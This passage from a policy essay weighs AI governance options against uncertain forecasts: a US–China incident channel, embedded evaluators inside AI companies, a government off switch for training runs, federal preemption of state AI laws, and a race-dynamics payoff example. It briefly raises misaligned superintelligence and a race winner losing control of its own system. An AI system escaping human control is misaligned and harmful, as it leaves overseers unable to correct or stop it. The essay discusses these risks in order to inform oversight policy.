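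Much still depends on details such as what counts as an "incident" and who answers the call. Before the leaders met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

According to Bessent, the leaders agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports a vaguer account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The Chinese summary of the talks included a pledge of more cooperation on AI, and the United States had not yet published its own summary when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China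 Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. Because the public knows about the agreement mainly from one official's interview, it would be easy to reinterpret later. Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China only days before the meeting, so the two governments are cooperating on accidents while still competing over who has the best AI.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would match it, according to the news agency ANI.

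The proposal relies on a modest forecast that dangerous abilities will appear inside a company some time before the public sees them. If an auditor visits once a year and a dangerous ability appears at a random moment, it will go unnoticed for six months on average. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it will nearly triple in those six months. An evaluator who is at the company every day might notice the dangerous ability within a week.

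Embedded evaluators would be most valuable if AI changed rapidly, when they might be the only outsiders who knew what was happening. But they could help only if they were free to warn a government, and a company could end a voluntary arrangement when a warning would embarrass it most. The White House Accord does not remove this weakness, because a company can meet its terms with an auditor who never works on the premises. A law that guaranteed access would be harder to escape and would still impose little burden if AI stalled.

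### Building a brake and using it

Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for global cooperation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, wants governments to be able to halt AI development altogether. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes MIRI's call for an "off switch" and for an international response to stop or strictly regulate the technology.

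Governments could build such a switch without using it. They might agree on how to track advanced chips, inspect data centres and stop a large training run, but let every run continue. If AI then stalled, they would have wasted the inspectors' salaries. Under an immediate ban, they would also have lost any benefits of further training. An unused switch is much closer to building capacity than to restriction. In the invented example used earlier, building capacity had a regret of 2 points if AI reached a plateau, while restriction had a regret of 20.

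The comparison leaves out misuse. A government that can stop any training run could use that power against a company it dislikes, or could refuse to lift an emergency halt. The power might also go unused when it is needed, because a country that was ahead in AI would have the least interest in stopping.

Winter and Bullock, writing for LawAI, consider a treaty banning frontier development a bad idea and say it has "no realistic chance" of becoming law soon. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution quoted in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Both forecasts are probably right about the next year or two. But political forecasts can discourage the negotiations that would prove them wrong, and a serious incident could change what voters demand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)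 reports that a group of American business leaders already wants the government to have authority to stop the release of catastrophically risky models. Such a domestic power would be far easier to create than a treaty, although it could not restrain foreign companies.

### Blocking state AI laws

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

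The moratorium would have lasted until about 2035. Several of the forecasts described at the start put AGI, or AI that can build its successor, before then. If they were right, states would have been unable to respond, and any new rule would have had to pass Congress. If AI reached a plateau, the moratorium would have spared companies many unnecessary rules, but people would also have lost some protection against existing products.

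Winter and Bullock think that people who would leave AI to the market usually doubt, at least tacitly, that it will become very powerful. This probably describes some supporters of the moratorium, but not all. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years might also want to block state laws, fearing that these laws would let China build it first. The two groups support the same policy despite their incompatible forecasts, which is weak evidence that the policy would work well under either one.

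Winter and Bullock object to blocking state laws mainly because of timing. Congress passes few laws, so if it overrides the states before it has a replacement, there may be no AI rules for years. They agree with industry that conflicting state laws would be expensive. They also think confidential reports about advanced models should go to the federal government, because states generally can't handle them securely.

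#### The case for one set of rules

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that a company operating in all 50 states needs rules it can follow everywhere. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He expects small businesses to suffer most, and some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

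CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that he attributes to faster adoption of AI. Nearly all the saving would disappear if state laws weren't slowing adoption, or if AI stalled and there was less worth adopting. Broadband Breakfast adds that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Schruers's complaint about conflicting rules doesn't depend on this estimate and is a better argument for federal law.

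#### The position in December 2026

After the Senate vote, the administration tried to restrain the states without a new law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's legislators that a bill on AI safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable", and the bill did not pass the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws in this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

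Members of Congress meanwhile proposed shorter blocks. In June two representatives, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill. If task lengths kept doubling every four months, they would grow about 500-fold over three years. But a three-year block expires on its own, so Congress would not have to pass a repeal if it proved to be a mistake.

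Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would change this to "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

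A federal floor risks much less on a forecast than a moratorium does. If AI accelerates, states can still respond, and if it stalls, the main loss is the cost of complying with different state rules. Companies would still face most of the patchwork that Schruers complains about, and courts would have to decide which state laws count as stronger. Those drawbacks seem acceptable while forecasts differ by decades, especially since a later Congress with better evidence could still choose one uniform standard.

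### Can a forecast start the race it predicts?

The most expensive arrangement in the table is the government "Manhattan Project" that Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in his *Situational Awareness* essays (2024). He calls it "inevitable" and would have the government spend trillions of dollars on it. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Critics worry that such forecasts could cause the race they describe.

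An invented example shows how. Suppose two countries can each either race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 2. A country that races alone gets 8, because it wins but takes dangerous shortcuts, and a country that holds back alone gets −10. Let *q* be the probability that the other country races. Racing is then better when:

*2q + 8(1 − q) > −10q + 10(1 − q)*

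This is true when *q* is above 1/7, or about 14%. If each government puts the chance at 10%, both hold back, but if a famous essay persuades both that it is 20%, both race. Each then ends up with 2 instead of 10, and the essay's forecast appears to have been correct.

But suppose racing alone is worth 12, because the winner gains lasting power over its rival. Each country then does better by racing, whatever it expects the other to do, so the race would happen even without any essay. The dispute is therefore largely about whether a lone winner would be better off than under mutual restraint.

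Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reply in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that this assumption makes a race dangerous for everyone, because rivals would have reason to start a war and the winner might lose control of its own system. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that other powers would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Winter and Bullock are less certain than Aschenbrenner about how events will unfold, but they think preparation would improve even his project. They contrast Aschenbrenner with Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, who would speed up technologies that favour defence so that nobody has to centralise AI development.

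False forecasts have contributed to arms races before. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its arsenal. For AI, the evidence is mixed. The belief that AI will be enormously powerful supports American export controls and the Force's aim of staying ahead, but it also helped persuade Trump and Xi to set up an incident channel. AI companies would compete for customers even if nobody talked about superintelligence. Forecasts probably intensify the rivalry, but they did not create it. Their effect depends a good deal on whether they come with the claim that the other side cannot be stopped.

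### How imagined futures shape policy

Scholars of science and technology study this influence as "sociotechnical imaginaries". Sheila Jasanoff, who developed the idea, uses the term for shared visions of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to bring about and that institutions help sustain. Oldenburg and Papyshev apply it to AI risk by comparing three texts: MIRI's warning about extinction; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks technology can solve every material problem; and a text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants communities to be free to refuse harmful AI.

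Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each outlook on AI makes some policies look pointless. People who expect extinction favour centralised control by experts, people who expect abundance reject regulation, and some critics of present harms come to see reform as futile. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to avoid "speculative dogmatism" and regulate pragmatically.

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach describe a "lock-in" effect, in which a government that has made large promises and investments has to keep going to justify them. The Super Intelligence Force could become an example, because a body set up to lead the world in superintelligence will find it awkward to report that superintelligence isn't coming.

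This research shows how people argue better than it shows what their arguments cause. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each outlook and did not trace the influence of any of the three on a particular law. Their charge of fatalism also fits some of the texts badly. MIRI asks for an off switch, which it would have no reason to do if it thought nobody could stop AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR does not treat AI as inevitable.

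Their pragmatic approach needs a forecast too. A government that deals only with present harms assumes that rapid change won't come, or that officials will have time to adapt if it does. Winter and Bullock admit that their own strategy rests on predictions. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, also assumed that AI would stay roughly as it was, though nobody called it speculative. It had no proper place for general-purpose models.
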